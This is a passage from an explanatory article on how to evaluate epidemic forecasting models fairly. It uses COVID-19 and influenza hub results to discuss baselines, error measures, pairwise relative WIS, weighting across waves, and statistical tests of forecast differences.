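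The ratio is also affected by any quirks of the baseline. For example, the baseline starts from raw daily counts but is scored against smoothed ones. On day 1 this mismatch helped to give it a MAPE of 29% in Delta but only 13% in Omicron. The mismatch therefore made every model's MAPE ratio look better in Delta than in Omicron, and the true improvement between the waves may be larger than it appears in the table. Starting the baseline from the 7-day average would give a cleaner comparison.

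### Two influenza seasons

The FluSight ensemble's results for influenza admissions, from Mathis and colleagues, are harder to interpret:

| Measure | Ensemble, 2021–22 | Baseline, 2021–22 | Ensemble, 2022–23 | Baseline, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, weekly admissions | 20.8 | 24.1 | 71.0 | 80.1 |
| WIS | 13.9 | 17.0 | 51.7 | 67.7 |
| Relative WIS | 0.82 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Log-scale WIS | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

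The ensemble's MAE more than tripled. Larger counts explain only part of this increase, because the ensemble's relative error also grew, unlike the neural network's, and its log-scale WIS rose by a third. The second season was harder to forecast, as the baseline's log-scale WIS rose by almost half. The ensemble's relative WIS improved slightly because its score worsened less than the baseline's.

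The ensemble's MAE rose from 0.86 times the baseline's in 2021–22 to 0.89 times in 2022–23, so its median forecasts became slightly less accurate relative to the baseline's. The improvement in relative WIS must therefore come from the intervals. Coverage of the baseline's 95% intervals fell from 83% of observations to 74%, which added to its penalties.

Excluding the baseline itself, 6 of 22 models beat it in 2021–22 and 12 of 17 did in 2022–23. Ten individual models qualified in both seasons, and relative WIS improved for all ten. The teams may well have learned from another season of data, but a baseline that predicted a steep rise poorly would have produced the same pattern.

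### Four waves of case forecasts

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* covers more waves, though for reported cases instead of admissions. The researchers compared MAPE four weeks ahead with two baselines, persistence and a straight-line continuation of the previous two weeks' trend. The ratios below divide the best model's MAPE by that of the persistence baseline:

| Wave | Persistence baseline | Best model | Its MAPE | Ratio | Models beating both baselines |
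|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August 2020 | 31% | Columbia_UNC-SurvCon | 14% | 0.45 | 4 |
| September 2020 to mid-February 2021 | 37% | IQVIA_ACOE-STAN | 5% | 0.14 | 13 |
| Mid-February to late July 2021 | 74% | USC-SI_kJalpha | 32% | 0.43 | 32 |
| Late July 2021 to mid-January 2022 | 47% | LANL-GrowthRate | 28% | 0.60 | 17 |

The best model of the fourth wave had a lower MAPE than the best model of the third, but it improved less on the baseline. The researchers defined the third wave to include the long decline of spring 2021. Percentage errors grow quickly when cases fall, which probably explains much of the baseline's 74% MAPE.

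The researchers conclude that modelling errors increased during the pandemic. But the baseline's error also varied widely and fell between the third and fourth waves, so the table doesn't show a steady loss of skill. Some of their supporting figures also need checking. For the fourth wave, they report a mean MAPE of 92% for the epidemiological models with a lower MAPE than either baseline. The baselines' MAPEs were 47% and 48%, so no model in that group could have had a MAPE above 48%.

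### Score every model on the same targets

Over the whole period, IQVIA_ACOE-STAN had the lowest MAPE, at 5%, and the next-best model had 31%. But as the researchers note, IQVIA_ACOE-STAN's available forecasts cover a relatively short time in which cases never changed direction, and its team stopped submitting after the second wave. To be included, a model needed forecasts for only 25% of a wave's target dates, or about six weeks of the 24-week second wave.

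The ratio of 0.14 is therefore misleading, because it divides an error from a few easy weeks by the baseline's error over the whole wave. Scoring the baseline on the same dates would fix this. If the baseline's MAPE on those dates was 6%, for example, the model added very little.

With many models, each missing different targets, the set that all of them forecast may be too small to use. Hubs then use pairwise comparison, which is how Mathis and colleagues calculated relative WIS. For each pair of models $i$ and $j$, the evaluator takes only the targets that both forecast and divides one average WIS by the other, giving $\theta_{ij}$. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its ratios against all $M$ models, divided by the same quantity for the baseline:

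$$\theta_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\theta_{ij}\Big)^{1/M}, \qquad \text{relative WIS}_i = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Suppose the baseline has a WIS of 10 in a quiet week and 100 in a surge week. Model A scores 8 and 80, while model B scores 9 in the quiet week and has no forecast for the surge. B's average of 9 looks far better than A's average of 44. Pairwise comparison gives A a relative WIS of 0.80 and B one of 0.90, correctly ranking A ahead for the week they both forecast.

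In the 2022–23 influenza season, average WIS and relative WIS ranked two models differently against the baseline. UNC_IDD-InfluPaint had an average WIS of 61.1, better than the baseline's 67.7, but its relative WIS was 1.05, slightly worse than the baseline. VTSanghani-ExogModel had an average WIS of 72.3, worse than the baseline, but a relative WIS of 0.98, slightly better. InfluPaint's forecasts covered 76% of the targets and ExogModel's covered 80%. InfluPaint's targets must have been easier than average and ExogModel's harder.

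Lemaitre and Lessler, who developed InfluPaint, report an even larger gap for its real-time forecasts in 2024–25. It ranked first of 36 models on average WIS and on MAE, but eleventh on relative WIS.

Pairwise comparison adjusts for how hard a model's targets were, but it can't show how the model would have done on targets it didn't forecast. In the example, B's relative WIS is based only on a quiet week, and B might have forecast the surge badly.

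This problem affected the best model in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024). The paper evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of reported cases made between July 2020 and December 2021. LNQ-ens1, a combination of three machine-learning models, did best on most measures and was the only model whose 95% intervals had coverage of at least 90% for the nation, states and counties alike. But its team stopped submitting in June 2021, before Delta. Forecasts generally did badly while cases were growing in winter 2020, Delta and Omicron, and LNQ-ens1 faced only the first of these periods.

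### Separate horizons, places and phases

One ratio per wave also hides differences between horizons. These are MAEs divided by the baseline's, from Wang and colleagues' daily results:

| Days ahead | Network, Delta | Network, Omicron | Four-week ensemble, Delta | Four-week ensemble, Omicron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 21 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
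| 28 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

By day 28, the network had lost most of its advantage over the baseline in Delta, but in Omicron its error was still about half the baseline's. The ensemble improved from Delta to Omicron mainly at short horizons. Its error relative to the baseline fell from 0.94 to 0.75 on day 7 but only from 0.90 to 0.84 on day 28. A single ratio for a whole wave mostly reflects the later weeks of the forecast, when errors are larger. In Omicron, days 22 to 28 accounted for 39% of the baseline's total error and days 1 to 7 for only 10%.

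The best method can also depend on how busy a place is. Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, divided 60 Pennsylvania counties into three groups by their average number of COVID-19 patients in hospital. They forecast only one week ahead, and their target was the number of patients in hospital, averaged over 14 days, not new admissions. Here is the MAPE for three of their methods:

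| Method | Low-intensity counties | Middle | High-intensity counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last value | **23.8%** | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| Exponential smoothing with a trend | 26.5% | **22.5%** | **15.5%** |
| Language model given the last eight values | 25.4% | 22.6% | 19.6% |

Exponential smoothing is more accurate than repeating the last value where there are many patients, but less accurate where there are few. A trend estimated from eight small, noisy counts probably makes the forecast worse, while larger counts make the trend easier to see.

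These results need some caution. Consecutive 14-day averages share seven days, so the last value already includes half of the days in the average being predicted. In the high-intensity counties, exponential smoothing was on average 5.4% too low, and MAPE favours low forecasts. The winning margins of 2.7 and 2.4 percentage points are also smaller than the typical spread between counties, which was 3 to 5 points. That spread doesn't settle whether the margins are real. Checking this would require the difference between the two methods within each county, which Makkuni and Joshi do not report.

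MAPE was lower in busier counties for all three methods, so a percentage error doesn't fully remove the effect of size. One reason is that random noise is larger relative to a small count. If a count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, a forecaster who knows that mean exactly still misses by about 18% of it on average. With a mean of 2,000, the average miss is about 2%. MAE therefore favours small waves, while MAPE tends to favour large ones.

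Grouping counties by their average doesn't separate quiet weeks from busy ones, so an evaluator also needs to split the results by phase. Lopez and colleagues used the estimated reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, to label each week in each state as rising, peak, falling or trough. They then fitted a regression to each model's log-transformed WIS, adjusting for horizon and the number of cases. Most models did better at peaks and troughs than while cases were rising or falling. Only the hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1 beat the baseline in every phase.

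Lopez and colleagues labelled each forecast by the epidemic phase of the week it predicted, not the week in which the team made it. This helps explain why scores were better at peaks even though forecasts often miss the turning point. A forecast that misses a peak has its largest errors in the weeks after the peak, and those weeks count as falling. An evaluator who labelled forecasts by the date they were made would count the same errors under "peak". Either choice is reasonable, but a report should state which one it uses.

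Splitting by phase can also mislead, because nobody knows the phase for certain until later. A model that predicted a 30% rise every week would look excellent in rising weeks but be useless as a warning. Evaluators should therefore show all the phases side by side and never rank models on the rise alone. They can also group forecasts by something known when the forecast is made, such as whether admissions had risen over the previous two weeks.

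### Average within each wave first

If an evaluator pools forecasts from several seasons, the largest season can determine the result. Lemaitre and Lessler calculated the FluSight ensemble's total WIS as 197,834 in 2023–24 and 554,066 in 2024–25. The second season makes up 74% of the combined total.

Suppose a new model's WIS was 20% lower than the ensemble's in 2023–24 and 10% higher in 2024–25. Its total WIS over both seasons could still be 2% higher than the ensemble's if 2024–25 contributed much more to the total. If both seasons count equally, using the geometric mean of the two WIS ratios, the new model is about 6% better.

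To count waves equally, the evaluator divides the model's average error by the baseline's within each wave, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios. With an ordinary average, the result can depend on which model's error is the denominator. If a model has half the baseline's error in one wave and double in the next, the ratios average 1.25, which makes the model look 25% worse. Dividing the baseline's error by the model's also gives an average of 1.25, which makes the baseline look 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. Across the two COVID-19 waves, the geometric mean of the MAE ratios is 0.62 for the neural network and 0.85 for the four-week ensemble.

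Equal weights are not always the best choice. A hospital system that cares about the total number of unexpected patients has good reason to give severe seasons more weight. Publishing the ratio for each wave lets readers apply their own weights.

The same problem arises when state and national forecasts go into one average. Frutos and colleagues report that the untrained FluSight ensemble had an average WIS of 2,590 for national forecasts in 2022–23 and 62 for state and territory forecasts. If each week's average covered 52 states and territories plus the nation, the national forecast would account for about 45% of the total. Mathis and colleagues left national forecasts out of their main averages for this reason.

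For each wave, the published table should show one absolute measure and one relative measure, with the baseline's values beside them. MAE measures how many patients the forecasts missed by on average, which planners can use directly. A log-scale score shows whether a change in MAE reflects more than the size of the wave, and it suits the medians that hubs collect better than MAPE does. Many tables give only the ratio of a model's score to the baseline's, so readers can't see whether the ratio fell because the model improved or because the baseline got worse.

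### Thousands of forecasts, two waves

Wang and colleagues' comparison contains 35,700 forecasts per model, made on 25 dates for 51 places and each of the following 28 days. These are enough to calculate which model had the lower error in these two waves, but they provide much less evidence about whether the same model will have the lower error in the next wave.

The reason is that their errors are related, across overlapping forecast dates as well as across states. Lopez and colleagues found signs that neighbouring states tended to have similar relative scores. More importantly, every forecast in a wave shares the same variant, the same testing habits and much the same immunity. If $n$ results have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth roughly

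$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.3$, the 510 Omicron forecasts for any one day ahead are worth about 3.3. Adding more places hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$. Conditions that affect a whole wave have varied only twice in this comparison, so for predicting the next wave, it is close to two independent trials.

If one model beats another in two waves, that is only weak evidence that it is better, because two equally good models would each have a one in four chance of winning both. A model would need to win five waves in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

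Frutos and colleagues' results show that the best method in one season can do badly in another. They tested six weighted ensembles. A weighted mean based on the previous two weeks was the best of these for national influenza forecasts in 2024–25, with a WIS 20% below the untrained ensemble's. Two seasons earlier, the same method's WIS had been 2.3 times the untrained ensemble's. For states and territories, a weighted median based on two weeks beat the untrained ensemble in all three seasons, by 13%, 3% and 4%. That is more encouraging, but a method only as good as the untrained ensemble would beat it in all three seasons by chance one time in eight, and they tried six methods. Frutos and colleagues suggest that the untrained ensemble may remain the better choice until one method outperforms it more consistently.

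Two standard techniques take some of the correlation into account. The Diebold–Mariano test, named after two economists, starts from the difference between two models' errors on each forecast date, averaged over all places. Call these differences $d_1, \dots, d_T$ and their mean $\bar d$. For forecasts $h$ weeks ahead, the test statistic is

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/T}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k$$

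where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ weeks apart. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is usually taken as evidence of a real difference.

Suppose one model's error averages 20 admissions lower than another's over ten weekly dates, and the differences have a standard deviation of 30. If the weeks were independent, the test statistic would be 2.1. If differences one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the statistic for four-week forecasts falls to 1.2. A common correction for small samples reduces it further, to 0.8, so a difference that looked significant could easily be due to chance.

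The test can show whether a model's lead is larger than ordinary week-to-week variation would produce. But it assumes that the differences vary around the same average throughout, which is doubtful when ten dates cover one rise, one peak and one fall. A significant result in one wave also can't show that the lead will carry over to another. The result depends on the error measure too, so the test may favour one model on absolute error and the other on squared error.

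A block bootstrap makes fewer assumptions about how the errors are distributed. The evaluator draws blocks of several consecutive forecast dates at random, with replacement, keeping all the places for each date together. They recalculate the ratio of the models' errors and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the ratio varies. Blocks need to be at least as long as the forecast horizon to preserve most of the correlation between errors on nearby dates. With only ten dates, each draw contains two or three blocks, so the interval for the ratio is unreliable.

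To learn about future waves, the evaluator would have to draw whole waves instead. With two waves, a draw can contain only Delta twice, Omicron twice, or one of each, which give the neural network an MAE relative to the baseline of 0.77, 0.50 and 0.62 respectively. Repeating the draw adds no information about waves unlike Delta or Omicron. Three waves would allow 10 combinations and five would allow 126, but the same limit would apply. Simulated outbreaks, such as the 324 that Béchade and colleagues used, can supply many independent waves, but only of the kinds that the simulation can produce.
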